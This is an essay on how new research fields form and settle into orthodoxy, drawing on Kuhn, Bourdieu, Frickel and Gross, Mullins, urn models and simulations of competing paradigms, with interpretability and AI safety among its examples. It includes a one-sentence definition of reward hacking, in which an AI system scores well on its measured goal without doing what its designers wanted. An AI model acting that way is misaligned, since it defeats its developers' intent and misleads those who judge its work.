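# How new research fields settle into orthodoxy, and when intervention can change their direction

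## What it means for a research field to settle

A research field is a group of researchers who share problems, methods, venues and training, and who judge one another's work. New fields tend to begin with little agreement about any of this. Most later settle on a standard way of working, which students then learn as the way the subject is done. Historians, philosophers and sociologists of science have argued about how that happens, especially since the 1960s, and the answer has practical importance for funders and founders. If a field's direction depends heavily on what its first members choose, a modest amount of money or effort at the start may change it in ways that a far larger amount could not later. Early intervention has little effect if technology, evidence and luck mostly decide the direction.

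Much of the vocabulary comes from Thomas Kuhn, an American physicist turned historian and philosopher of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn treated science as the work of communities, and in a 1969 postscript he warned against confusing a community with its subject matter. Heat was a topic of research for a long time without belonging to any one group of specialists. No physics community existed before the mid-nineteenth century, when parts of mathematics and natural philosophy merged to form it. A field holds together because its members have had similar training and have drawn similar lessons from the same literature. A working specialty may have only a hundred members. One example is the "phage group", biologists who studied the viruses that infect bacteria. Before the group became famous, anyone trying to identify its members would have had to look at who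 came to the special conferences, who received draft manuscripts, and who wrote to and cited whom.

### Electricity before and after Franklin

Such a group shares what Kuhn calls a *paradigm*, the model achievements and assumptions that a field's members use to judge which problems and solutions count. Newton's *Opticks* provided one for eighteenth-century physicists who studied light. It taught that light consists of particles, so they looked for the pressure those particles should exert on solid bodies.

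Kuhn's chapter *The Route to Normal Science* describes how electrical research acquired its first paradigm. In the early eighteenth century there were almost as many views of electricity as there were important experimenters. They read one another's books but could not agree on which effects were basic. Some started from attraction and the charge that rubbing produces. They treated repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound and put off studying conduction, which Stephen Gray had only recently discovered. Others took attraction and repulsion to be equally fundamental, but they also had trouble with conduction. A third group started from conduction and thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, but they struggled to explain attraction and repulsion. Each writer had to build the subject again from its foundations and was fairly free to choose which facts to build on. Almost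 no early writers mentioned that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, because the bounce looked mechanical to them.

Only the people who believed electricity was a fluid had reason to try to bottle it. Their attempts led in the early 1740s to the Leyden jar, a glass jar that stores electric charge, which at least two investigators invented independently. Benjamin Franklin's success in explaining the jar did more than anything else to win the next generation over to his theory, even though the theory never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Kuhn observed that a theory has to look better than its rivals to become a paradigm, but that it never explains everything.

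Sometime between 1740 and 1780, electricians became able to take the foundations of their subject for granted. Kuhn called the work that followed *normal science*, meaning research that builds on an accepted achievement instead of questioning it. Electricians designed special equipment and studied a few selected effects in great detail. Their shared assumptions helped Charles-Augustin de Coulomb find his law of electrical force. Earlier experimenters had tried to measure electrical forces with ordinary pan balances and had found no consistent pattern. Coulomb built an apparatus to measure the force between point charges because he already accepted the theory that every particle of the electrical fluid acts on every other at a distance. Electricians increasingly reported such work in articles for one another, whereas Franklin had written books for anyone who was curious.

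Some holdouts did not convert. The Abbé Nollet, the most influential electrician on the Continent in mid-century, "lived to see himself the last of his Sect" apart from a single pupil, as Franklin wrote in his memoirs. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed that there were two electrical fluids rather than one, and electricians stayed divided on the point for many years. They soon concluded that no experiment could distinguish the two theories, and got on with their work. A settled field can therefore contain a long-running dispute, provided that nobody's daily research depends on the outcome.

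Kuhn's later chapter *The Response to Crisis* describes two further stages in his sequence, crisis and revolution. Every paradigm faces results that do not fit, and scientists mostly wait. For sixty years, calculations from Newton's theory gave only half the observed motion of the Moon's perigee, the point of its orbit nearest the Earth. Hardly anyone gave up the theory, and in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the mistake was in the mathematics. A crisis begins when a field's leading members come to see some misfit as more than another puzzle, and their competing repairs blur the rules of normal work. Research then resembles that of the early schools, although the area of disagreement is smaller. The old approach may still solve the problem, or the field may leave it for a later generation. Kuhn called the change a revolution if an incompatible paradigm instead replaces the old one, in whole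 or in part.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* reports that scholars still dispute whether any revolution in the strictly Kuhnian sense has happened. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that the idea of a field normally sustaining only one paradigm at a time was rigid and dogmatic. Kuhn's account of how rival schools come to share a way of working is the part most relevant to influencing a field early, and one can accept it without accepting his theory of revolutions.

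People usually call a field *pre-paradigmatic* when its members do not yet agree on what the problem is or how to approach it. Kuhn came to regret part of that wording. He wrote in 1969 that the early schools each had a paradigm too, and that the paradigm's character changes later, when researchers can use it to identify puzzles that a capable person can expect to solve.

Researchers today apply the word "pre-paradigmatic" to their own fields. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, thought it fitted interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, because the field had no consensus on its objects of study, its methods or how to evaluate results. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, disagreed about mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to work out a network's internal mechanisms. Sharkey argued that it had a paradigm from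 the start because it took most of its concepts and experiments from computational neuroscience, such as finding out what a single neuron responds to, or disabling a part to see what changes. But Sharkey granted that someone who classes the work under machine learning could fairly call it pre-paradigmatic. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, found that once-scattered communities had gathered under one name while the field's scope and standards were still changing. If the label depends on which parent discipline one has in mind, it is too coarse, and it is more useful to ask what a field's members have stopped arguing about.

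### Problem, methods and membership

When a field settles, its researchers may have stopped arguing about what the problem is, which methods are acceptable, or whom to admit and train. They can settle these questions years apart.

Researchers still disagree about the problem itself in forecasting when artificial general intelligence will arrive. Some AI researchers consider the question mistaken because capabilities emerge unevenly and there is no single threshold to predict. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) presents the counterargument that a threshold of "every task at human expert level" is coherent however unevenly AI reaches it. More data will not end this disagreement, because the two sides would use the data for different purposes.

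The methods a field agrees on often reflect its founders' backgrounds. In fields that grew out of technical disciplines, researchers tend to sideline or misread interviews and other qualitative work. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes one such field, where it took deliberate advocacy to move qualitative methods towards acceptance, even though the researchers who wanted to use them were studying problems the field already recognised.

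A field's membership settles through its institutions. Kuhn noted that groups in the natural sciences have usually founded specialist journals and societies, and claimed a place in the curriculum, at about the time they first accepted a single paradigm. Students then accept the theory on the authority of teachers and textbooks, because they have no alternatives and lack the competence to judge any. The agreement therefore continues with each new intake of students without anyone having to argue for it.

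A field can be settled in some respects and not in others. In the early nineteenth century, John Dalton's atomic theory gave chemists a common set of tools, such as the rule that elements combine in fixed proportions by weight. They all used these tools while disagreeing, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms exist. Agent foundations, a theoretical branch of AI safety, is in roughly the opposite position. According to *Pre-paradigmatic*, a page by the agent foundations research group Dovetail, researchers generally agree on a cluster of problems but not on concepts or methods for attacking them. Young fields such as nanotechnology and synthetic biology also differ noticeably from one place to another, as Merz and Sormani point out in *Configuring New Research Fields*, so a question may be closed in one laboratory and open in another.

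### Orthodoxy as a matter of position

A field's *orthodoxy* is the set of problems, methods and standards that it rewards and teaches as normal. For Kuhn, people acquire it by learning from the same examples. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu focused instead on the positions people hold in the field. *La spécificité du champ scientifique* (Bourdieu, 1975) describes science as a competition for a monopoly of scientific authority. According to *The Peculiar History of Scientific Reason* (Bourdieu, 1991), the competitors hold unequal amounts of scientific capital, meaning peer recognition for past successes and institutional authority. Those with the most capital tend to promote a definition of good science that suits what they already do. The heads of large research organisations, for instance, have the staff and equipment for big surveys, so they make the large random sample and its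 statistical analysis the standard for everyone. Heterodoxy is the position of those who challenge that standard. Newcomers can follow a strategy of succession, which keeps their innovations within accepted limits in return for a predictable career, or a riskier strategy of subversion. Defenders and challengers of orthodoxy also share unquestioned assumptions, which Bourdieu called doxa.

Bourdieu criticised Kuhn for suggesting that revolutions happen because a paradigm is exhausted. Kuhn's account implies that a field should drift into crisis once its approach stops producing results, whereas Bourdieu's implies that it might carry on for as long as the same people control posts and publication. Bourdieu still did not think scientific results were arbitrary, because in his view researchers in the most independent fields have only their rivals as an audience, and those rivals accept nothing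 but scientific competence, so the struggle for position forces everyone to do better science.

### Influence at the start

People can influence what a field settles on in two main ways. One is *agenda-setting*, which means influencing which problems a field works on and what counts as progress on them. For example, the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned philosophical worries about advanced AI into five technical problems, including reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its measured goal without doing what its designers wanted. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits that agenda with giving rise to several lines of work, including interpretability. That is probably too much credit, since Barez and colleagues trace attempts to understand the inner workings of neural networks back to the 1980s. An agenda can bring together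 existing work as well as start new work, and it is hard to tell which happened without looking closely.

*Field-building* is deliberate work to start, enlarge or redirect a field through grants, training, jobs, meetings and journals. For example, a foundation might fund doctoral places and a yearly conference in a subject that no department teaches yet. Field-building reverses the order Kuhn found in the natural sciences, where an impressive achievement usually came first and journals and societies accompanied its acceptance. He made an exception for medicine, technology and law, which exist to meet a need outside science. He also remarked that the trappings of a specialty had recently acquired a prestige of their own. A field-builder can thus give a group the outward signs of maturity before it has an achievement comparable to Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar.

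The case for intervening early rests on the idea of an *early window*, a period when a given effort can change a field's direction more than it could later. Five fellowships may decide who teaches the next generation in a field of twenty people, but they will have little effect in a field of two thousand. Not everyone thinks the best time to intervene is at the beginning. The Starnberg group, German scholars of the 1970s, proposed a three-phase theory in which the best time depends on the field's phase of development.

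Kuhn thought the narrowing of attention that comes with settling was essential to progress, and settling is not in itself a failure. Coulomb could not have designed his experiment in the 1730s, when the field was still divided into quarrelling schools. The worry behind early intervention is that a field might settle on a poor choice when a better one was within reach, and then stay with it.

Whether that worry justifies action depends on two questions of fact. One is whether early choices have lasting effects. In *Self-Organization, Competition, and Succession in the Dynamics of Scientific Revolution*, Sterman and Wittenberg (1993) built a computer model in which paradigms compete for members. A paradigm's chance of becoming dominant depended largely on the circumstances at its founding and was only weakly related to its explanatory power. Among paradigms that survived their early phase,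 those with greater explanatory power tended to last longer. The model has many self-reinforcing loops built into it, so the result shows how early accidents could matter but not how often they do.

The other question is whether anyone can tell early enough which choices are good. If nobody can, lasting effects make intervention more dangerous as well as more powerful, because mistakes will last too. The early study of electricity suggests that good choices can be hard to recognize. A careful patron in 1740 who compared the rival schools against all the known facts would have had little reason to back the one that treated electricity as a fluid, because its theory could barely explain the attractions and repulsions that everyone had already seen.

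## How a new field forms: grievances, resources, recruits and a name

Kuhn's account of electricity begins with rival schools already at work. Before that, a few researchers with a common interest become a group that can hire, teach and publish. Sociologists have studied this step since the 1960s, and many consider organisation central to it. If they are right, founders and funders can help a field form, because money and effort produce organisation more reliably than they produce discoveries.

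### A movement against the prevailing view

In the widely cited paper *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, the sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005) borrowed from research on political protest to explain how disciplines, subfields and schools of thought form. They argued that these arise out of *scientific/intellectual movements*, which they defined as collective efforts to pursue a research programme despite resistance from other scholars. People whose ideas nobody opposes can pursue them as normal science, so the theory would not cover a field that grew up around an uncontroversial new instrument.

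The core members of a movement in this sense also knowingly pursue a fairly coherent programme, with some organised cooperation among them. Frickel and Gross considered every movement political because its success would shift posts, money and attention from some scholars to others. Movements are also temporary. Their members may want to open up a neglected topic, bring a new theory or method to an old one, or redraw the border between two fields.

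The theory has four propositions about what makes a movement more likely to start or succeed, other things being equal. The first is that movements are more likely to start when high-status scholars have complaints about the main intellectual tendencies of their day. *R5* (2023), a detailed set of reading notes on the article, explains that breaking with the mainstream can ruin a career, so people seldom do it for tactical advantage alone and need a real grievance. Senior scholars are in the best position to take that risk. One example is Harold Garfinkel's opposition to Talcott Parsons, the leading American sociological theorist of the mid-twentieth century. It gave rise to ethnomethodology, the study of how people make sense of everyday situations. Garfinkel had trained under Parsons at Harvard, so this revolt began close to the centre of the discipline.

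Grievance may start a movement, but under the second proposition its success depends on resources. Members need money, opportunities to publish, jobs that eventually become secure, and departments and networks through which to coordinate. They also need prestige, which is scarce because a scholarly community can attend to only a few positions at a time. A group that monopolises prestige can hold back its competitors. Junior members contribute more than their status suggests by doing the routine research that earns a movement credibility, editing journals and running conferences. A movement can improve these conditions somewhat, but they are mostly outside its control.

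The third proposition is that a movement does better the more access it has to places where members repeatedly meet potential recruits, such as laboratories, conferences, research retreats and especially departments with graduate programmes. One advocate with a post in such a department can reach every new class of students.

Finally, members have to present their ideas in a way that appeals to the concerns of people already in the field, which Frickel and Gross called *framing*. A scholar who thinks of herself as a rigorous empiricist is unlikely to join a movement presented as a revolt against measurement. Members also have to say what unites them, tell a story about where the movement came from, and explain how it differs from its competitors.

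### A name for scattered work

Economic sociology in the United States shows how much framing can help a new field. Convert and Heilbron (2007), in *Where Did the New Economic Sociology Come From?*, identified 31 key authors of the subfield, collected their career histories, and traced their citations of one another between 1980 and 2000. The earliest studies dated from the 1970s, and their authors did not call them economic sociology. In the later 1980s a few academic entrepreneurs revived that term, which Max Weber and Émile Durkheim had helped to establish around 1900, and added "new" to it. This let them claim to be renewing the discipline, and they set themselves apart from neo-Marxists and from an interdisciplinary movement called socioeconomics.

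Convert and Heilbron concluded that these boundaries united the subfield more than any approach did. Its two main currents were network analysis and neo-institutionalism, here meaning the study of how organisations adopt accepted rules and forms. Researchers in the two currents had paid little attention to each other, but they cited each other more widely once they had a common label.

The case fits the four propositions well. Nearly half the key authors had direct or indirect links to Harrison White, an already highly regarded network analyst at Harvard, and the Russell Sage Foundation's support quickly gave the subfield institutional standing. But much of what helped was beyond any organiser's control. American universities awarded about 150 sociology doctorates in 1960 and more than 700 in 1976, which produced a large generation of researchers looking for new approaches. The number of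 undergraduates majoring in sociology then fell from 36,000 in 1974 to 12,000 in 1985, while economists expanded into sociologists' subjects and business schools grew. Convert and Heilbron argued that personal contacts alone could not explain the subfield. They also chose which authors to study by their participation in the events that built it, so their data don't show how many similar relabelling efforts failed.

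### How far case studies can go

That problem affects the whole theory, as Frickel acknowledged nine years after publishing it. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, interviewed him in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014). Frickel said that other scholars had mostly added elements to the theory and had not challenged its basic argument. Much of the evidence still came from detailed histories of single movements, which he said do not yield general knowledge and reveal little about the wider political and institutional forces at work.

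Frickel wanted explicitly comparative research, for example on whether movements arise in the same way in different disciplines and countries, whether some kinds of university nurture them more than others, and whether some subjects hardly produce any. He had not yet worked out how to identify and code movements systematically over several decades. When Muehlhauser asked who might apply the theory, Frickel suggested academics who want to change the direction of their field, but said the "product" was still under development as a recipe for doing so.

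As the essay *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* points out, Frickel and Gross also considered failed movements, which is better than studying successes alone. But a movement has to make some progress before it leaves enough of a record for a historian to find. The essay also objects that a list of favourable conditions is not really a general theory, and that we would learn more by studying how particular institutions and networks produced their effects. A funder would have the same complaint, because knowing that recruitment matters is not enough to decide between paying for a summer school and paying for a professorship.

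The theory also largely leaves out the role of evidence. Frickel and Gross followed a tradition in the sociology of science that uses the same kinds of social cause to explain why people accept true and false beliefs. Frickel told Muehlhauser that new ideas are necessary but not sufficient, and that "knowledge advances not in spite of politics, but because of it". His example was the campaign against climate science in the United States, which succeeded in blocking policy. The campaign is good evidence that organisation can defeat data in politics, but weaker evidence about research fields, because it did not change climate scientists' conclusions.

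### From pairs of colleagues to a specialty

The American sociologist Nicholas Mullins had earlier tried to describe the order in which a group's social ties develop. Mullins (1972), in *The development of a scientific specialty*, used the phage group, the biologists whom Kuhn had also mentioned as an example of a small research community. Harvey (2012), in *Social Research Glossary*, summarises and criticises the resulting model, which has four stages:

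- In the *normal* stage, a few scientists have come to see a problem in a similar way. They may never have met, and nobody is training students to work on it. Despite the name, this is closer to Kuhn's period of early schools than to his normal science.
- In the *network* stage, scientists discuss the problem regularly in twos and threes, write papers together and begin to recruit. Without some early research success the group goes no further.
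- In the *cluster* stage, members know that they are a group, and outsiders often have a name for them. A cluster usually has at least three researchers with doctorates, plus graduate students, at one or a few institutions.
- In the *specialty* stage, there is a regular route for training people and placing them in jobs that belong to the specialty. Former students have taken posts elsewhere, and the close community of the cluster has gone.

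Mullins thought that most groups fail. A group that succeeds needs a research programme, someone to organise it, a place to train students, and money.

The physicist Max Delbrück supplied much of this for the phage group. In the early 1940s he realised that ordinary university teaching would not give him enough students soon enough to keep up the momentum of his early discoveries with Salvador Luria, so he set up a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island in New York. More than 40 per cent of the group were physicists. Turnover was high, and even most of the earliest members did not stay. At any one time the network consisted largely of pairs and groups of three. The course kept bringing in new people, so the group could grow without a large, stable core.

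Harvey objects that historians defined the phage group only in retrospect, and that Mullins made its growth look more natural than it was. Delbrück, Leo Szilard and other physicists had decided in 1933–34 to move into biology, and they went looking for biologists to work with. If Harvey is right, the model underrates deliberate planning, which is encouraging for founders. Harvey's more damaging objection is to Mullins's later use of the model on American sociology. Harvey found Mullins's history of the Chicago school seriously inaccurate and said it grouped together people who had held quite different views. If historians can find the model's stages in almost any successful group by choosing whom to include, the stages are not much use for predicting which group will succeed next.

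### Physiologists in philosophy posts

Mullins did not try to explain where the jobs and money came from. Joseph Ben-David and Randall Collins had already put the job market at the centre of their explanation of how experimental psychology began. *Social factors in the origins of a new science* (1966) compared Germany with Britain, France and the United States. The ideas needed for an experimental science of the mind were available in several countries well before the science existed. Ben-David and Collins argued that ideas grow into a discipline where people can use them to create a new kind of job for themselves.

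German universities met that condition in the 1870s. Physiology had expanded quickly in the middle of the century, but each university typically had only one chair, and by the 1870s fairly young men held most of them. Philosophy had more chairs and less competition for them. An ambitious physiologist could therefore advance his career by moving to philosophy, but he risked losing standing because physiology had more scientific prestige. He could protect his standing by applying physiology's methods to philosophers' questions about the mind. Ben-David and Collins called this *role hybridisation*. Their main example was Wilhelm Wundt, who taught at Heidelberg for seventeen years without obtaining the chair of physiology. He took a chair of philosophy at Zurich in 1874, moved to another at Leipzig a year later, and opened his psychological laboratory there in 1879.

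By the end of the century Germany had ten psychological institutes at public universities, according to *From Science to Therapy*. Britain and France had people with similar ideas, but most had private means or secure positions as general intellectuals, so they had less reason to create a new profession.

Historians have disputed the German part of the story. Wundt's laboratory did not make psychology an independent discipline in German universities. Experimental psychologists continued to hold philosophy posts and had to present their work as useful to philosophy. Many philosophers resented the competition and petitioned in 1913 against appointing more psychologists to philosophy chairs. *Psychologism* (Kusch, 1995) calls this reaction "role purification". A new field can start by taking vacant posts in a neighbouring discipline, but it then depends on people who may want those posts back.

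### Fields that outsiders started

In all these accounts, the founders already had a place in academia. Arthur (2009), in *Thinking Outside the Master's House*, argued that many disciplines instead began with contentious collective action by political and intellectual outsiders. Arthur called these efforts *New Knowledge Movements* and examined two cases, women's studies and Asian American studies in the United States.

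Asian American studies came out of student protest. In 1968 students at San Francisco State College, including Asian American groups, began a strike that lasted almost five months, demanding, among other things, a school of ethnic studies. The college opened one in 1969. Women's studies grew out of the women's movement, and San Diego State set up one of the first programmes in 1970 after a campaign by students, staff and local activists. These founders had little standing with established scholars, but they could disrupt a university, and an administration can create a department without first convincing the relevant discipline that its subject is worth studying.

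Frickel and Gross had partly allowed for cases like these. They noted that the sudden arrival of new kinds of scholar can set off a movement, as when women and African Americans entered urban studies in the 1960s and found that its accepted wisdom did not match their experience. But the student strikers do not fit well with another of their expectations, that older scholars would lead movements tied to political causes because older scholars can bear the risk to their careers.

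Arthur's evidence has the same weakness as theirs, since it consists of two histories, drawn from secondary sources, of fields that survived. Timing also seems to have mattered a great deal. Frickel observed in 2014 that women's studies, African American studies and Chicano studies all gained degree programmes in the 1970s. When several fields appear together, universities becoming more open to new fields probably explains more than the skill of any one group of founders. It seems safest to read the first proposition as describing one common route into academic life, and to treat protest as another that was open at certain times.

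### Measuring emergence from citations

Frickel hoped in 2014 that publication data might help to replace histories of single fields with comparisons between fields. Two studies from 2026 show how much progress researchers have made toward that.

*Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas* (Nakajima, Sasaki and Aida, 2026) looks for the moment when separate literatures join up. It builds co-citation networks, in which two papers are linked if a third cites both, and measures each network's *modularity*. This is the extent to which links fall inside separate clusters, compared with a random network where each paper keeps its overall weight of links. Zero means no more clustering than chance would produce. Modularity falls if researchers start to cite work from several clusters together.

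Nakajima and colleagues tested the idea on samples of papers from three areas: higher-order network science (16,530 papers), which studies interactions among three or more things at once, such as group conversations; superstring theory (24,275); and graph representation learning (45,433), a branch of machine learning for data in the form of networks. They calculated modularity for overlapping three-year periods and repeated each calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the papers, to check that the result did not depend on a handful of papers.

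Modularity fell in all three areas at about the expected time. In superstring theory it fell mainly in the mid-1980s, after Michael Green and John Schwarz removed a serious inconsistency from the theory in 1984. In higher-order network science it fell from 0.820 for the literature before 2020 to 0.549 for the literature from 2020 onwards. The share of co-citations that crossed disciplines rose from 30.9 to 37.3 per cent.

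The areas differed in how much of the fall depended on a single paper. In higher-order network science, only about a fifth of the fall remained in resamples that left out one review article from 2020. When the corresponding paper was left out, about half remained in superstring theory and four fifths in graph representation learning. In superstring theory, a set of lecture notes by the physicist John Ellis did the most to connect the literature, though hardly anyone cited it.

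Nakajima and colleagues' method cannot establish that a well-timed review can create a field. They point out that people may write a review because an area has already begun to form. They also picked three areas that they knew had emerged or changed, so their results don't show how often modularity falls without a field following. Some fields form without any such fall, such as computational social science. Nakajima and colleagues cite research showing that its literature became more fragmented between 2000 and 2020.

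The second study separates starting an area from joining one. In *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones*, Lockhart, Sourati and colleagues (2026) analysed tens of millions of articles published since 1990. They mapped scientific concepts, placing two close together if the recent pattern of papers and authors made it likely that someone would combine them. An area counted as *emerging* if its concepts were moving closer together, its papers were multiplying at an increasing rate, and it had already attracted substantial attention. They credited each emerging area to the countries of the ten scientists closest to its centre. They called a paper *prescient* if it combined ideas in a way that was very improbable when it appeared and later became routine.

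Chinese scientists appeared in almost three times as many emerging areas as American scientists, with four times as many people in each. China took the lead in these areas about five years before it caught up with the United States and the European Union in total authors. The pattern was different for prescient work. Papers from the United States, Britain and the European Union were much more likely to combine disciplines in unusual ways. The gap was smaller for unusual combinations of topics, where China had the largest total share.

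Lockhart and colleagues attribute the difference to funding and research culture, and suggest that a country which optimises for joining promising areas quickly may become less able to start them. Their data show only where authors work and what they combine, so this explanation is a conjecture. They also raise the possibility that surprising work is more likely to start a trend if it comes from a prestigious place. Prescience has to be judged in hindsight, and a paper can score highly because its author foresaw a change that would have happened anyway.

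Neither study does quite what Frickel asked for, because citations and keywords record what researchers eventually published. They reveal little about the grievances, job offers and summer courses in the sociological accounts, and almost nothing about groups that dissolved before publishing much.

### What an early organiser can affect

On Frickel and Gross's account, an organiser has the most influence over recruitment and framing. She can also look for a respected scholar who is already dissatisfied, but she can do little to create that dissatisfaction. Judging by Arthur's cases, she would do better to approach students, activists and whoever in the university has the authority to open a programme. The better advice probably depends on whether the new field needs approval from neighbouring fields to get posts.

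Timing matters more in Mullins's model, where a training course is most valuable once a group has an early success to build on but too few students to pursue it. Ben-David and Collins's account leaves an organiser the least to do, since neither Wundt nor anyone else planned the shortage of physiology chairs. An organiser could still look for a neighbouring discipline with vacancies, and a funder could create the posts. Convert and Heilbron's history suggests that choosing a name and deciding whom it excludes can be effective and take few resources, if there is already good work to put under the name.

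Most of this concerns whether a field forms, but an organiser may care more about its direction. Delbrück influenced both. Phage researchers had been working on different viruses, so they could not easily compare results. In 1944 he persuaded colleagues to concentrate on seven phage strains that infect a single kind of bacterium, and the students who later came to Cold Spring Harbor learned to work with those strains.

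## How a small early lead becomes dominance

Each student who learned to work with Delbrück's seven phage strains made them a better choice for the next student, who would have more results to compare with and more colleagues to ask. Economists say a choice has *increasing returns* if it becomes more attractive as more people make it. Increasing returns can turn a small early lead into a large one, but a school of thought dominates its field only if its size attracts newcomers strongly enough.

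### Two schools and an urn

Suppose a new field has two schools, A and B, with one member each. Newcomers arrive one at a time, and each joins a school with probability equal to that school's share of the current members. This would happen if every newcomer became the student of a randomly chosen researcher. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn, because it works like drawing a ball at random from an urn that starts with one red and one blue ball, putting it back with another of the same colour, and repeating.

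The first newcomer is equally likely to join either school. If she joins A, it has two of the three members, so the second newcomer joins A with probability 2/3. The chance that both join A is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both join B is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one joining each. In general, after *n* newcomers, A is equally likely to have any number of members from 1 to *n* + 1. This is because any particular sequence of choices in which *k* newcomers join A and the rest join B has probability *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!, where *k*! means 1 × 2 × ... × *k*. There are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such sequences, so the probability that exactly *k* newcomers join A is the product of the two expressions, which is 1/(*n* + 1) for every *k*.

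The shares eventually settle, because one more member hardly changes the proportions of a large group. A's final share is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. There is a 20 per cent chance that one school ends up with more than 90 per cent of the field, but only a 2 per cent chance that one ends up with more than 99 per cent, so near-total dominance is rare. The urn is a simple case of *path dependence*, in which an outcome depends on the order of early events, some of them accidental.

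Even under this mild process, intervention has more effect early, while the field is small, because a school's expected final share always equals its current share. If a funder adds five people to one of two equal schools in a field of 20, that school has 15 of 25 members and an expected final share of 60 per cent. In an evenly split field of 2,000, the same five people raise the expected share to only 50.1 per cent. The outcome is also less certain in the small field, where the final share will typically differ from 60 per cent by about ten percentage points in either direction.

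For one school to take over, its pull on newcomers has to grow more than in proportion to its size. Suppose each newcomer meets a researcher at random on two occasions, joins a school only if both researchers belong to it, and otherwise starts again. The odds of joining each school then follow the squares of their sizes, so a school with two members is four times as likely to get the next newcomer as a school with one, instead of twice as likely. If each school starts with one member, there is a 54 per cent chance that the school that gets the first newcomer also gets every later one. Even if it doesn't, one school eventually gets every recruit from some point on. If pull grows less than in proportion to size, as when the odds follow the square roots of the sizes, the two schools drift towards equal shares. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky,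 2023) analyses a large class of such processes and describes how monopolies emerge as reinforcement passes from weaker than proportional to stronger.

Ordinary hiring procedures could turn a school of thought's small lead into dominance. A school with 60 per cent of a field's researchers would have a majority on about 68 per cent of randomly chosen five-person hiring committees. If each majority hired from its own school, the larger school would fill about 68 per cent of the jobs, and its share of the field would grow.

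### Increasing returns and lock-in

The economist W. Brian Arthur did much to bring these ideas into economics in the 1980s, partly by working with mathematicians on generalised urn models. In his best-known model, two technologies compete for customers who arrive in random order. Half the customers naturally prefer one technology and half the other, and each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it.

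The same reasoning applies to schools of thought. Suppose a newcomer's preference for one school is worth as much to him as ten extra colleagues. As long as neither school leads by more than ten members, everyone follows his own taste, and the lead goes up and down as if by coin tosses. Once a school leads by eleven, every later newcomer joins it, even those who prefer the other one. It takes 121 newcomers on average to produce that lead. The field is then in *lock-in*, a state in which most members would lose too much by switching to an alternative, even a better one. The losing school might have become the more useful one if it had grown, but no single newcomer gains by joining it first.

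This outcome depends on people reacting to each group's size in a simple, predictable way. In *Competing Technologies*, Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar (2010) ran Arthur's model with consumers who were less certain or more reflective about their choices. Lock-in could then disappear, and the technologies tended to remain in competition. Changing consumers' natural preferences did not change the system's course, but changing how the technologies benefited from their networks of users sometimes led one to replace the other in an orderly way. If research fields work similarly, a funder who wants to help a smaller school may achieve more by reducing the advantages of size than by making the school's ideas more appealing. The funder could, for instance, guarantee the school's students jobs or pay for data that both schools can use.

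Some political scientists and sociologists who borrowed the idea of path dependence made it too rigid. Crouch and Farrell (2002), in *Breaking the Path of Institutional Development*, objected that studies of institutions used it so deterministically that they could hardly account for change. In the original urn model, the alternatives remain possible, and people may return to one when they see a need to. Path dependence is also hard to prove, because anyone can look back at a dominant school and find an early accident that favoured it. Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, considered it indisputable that past choices influence later outcomes, but much harder to establish how strongly and by what mechanism.

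### A simulation of scientific schools

Urn models don't capture how research differs from buying a video recorder, because the schools in them never discover anything or lose members. Sterman and Wittenberg's simulation, in which paradigms compete for members, includes both discoveries and departures.

In 1985, John Sterman, a modeller at the MIT Sloan School of Management, published a computer model of the rise and fall of a single paradigm. Wittenberg (1990), in *On the Very Idea of a System Dynamics Model of Kuhnian Science*, pointed out that confidence in rival paradigms was a fixed number in that model, so deleting the rivals would change nothing. But Kuhn had insisted that scientists reject one paradigm only when they accept another. Sterman and Wittenberg then built a model in which many paradigms compete.

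Each paradigm has members, puzzles and a level of *confidence*. Confidence is 0 if the members are certain the paradigm is false, 0.5 if they are as unsure as possible, and 1 if they are certain it is true. Members work on the puzzles and solve most of them fairly quickly. A puzzle that remains unsolved for long enough becomes an *anomaly*. Confident members take longer to recognise a puzzle as an anomaly, because they expect to solve it within the paradigm eventually.

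Members' confidence in their paradigm rises when they solve puzzles quickly and falls when anomalies accumulate. They also compare it with its rivals, and lose confidence if a rival has solved more puzzles or has fewer anomalies. Undecided people change their minds faster than those who are nearly certain that the paradigm is right or wrong.

In Sterman and Wittenberg's model, the total number of scientists is constant, so one paradigm can grow only by taking members from another. Members tend to leave a paradigm if they have less confidence in it than members of the dominant paradigm have in theirs. They go mostly to large paradigms whose members are confident. Sterman and Wittenberg assumed that size attracts scientists because large paradigms get more funding, train more students and have more influence over academic careers. As a paradigm grows, its size attracts more recruits, and its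 additional members solve more puzzles, which raises confidence and attracts still more.

Every paradigm eventually runs into difficulty, because its members apply it to phenomena further and further from the ones it was made to explain. The formula is

D = (SP/C)^y

where D is the average difficulty of new puzzles, SP is the number of puzzles the paradigm has solved so far, C is its explanatory power, and y sets how fast difficulty rises with progress. Sterman and Wittenberg set y at 1. A weak paradigm with C = 200 then reaches a difficulty of 1 after 200 solved puzzles, and a strong one with C = 800 reaches it after 800. As puzzles get harder, more of them become anomalies. Confidence starts to fall, members become quicker to notice further anomalies, and the loops that built the paradigm up now speed its collapse.

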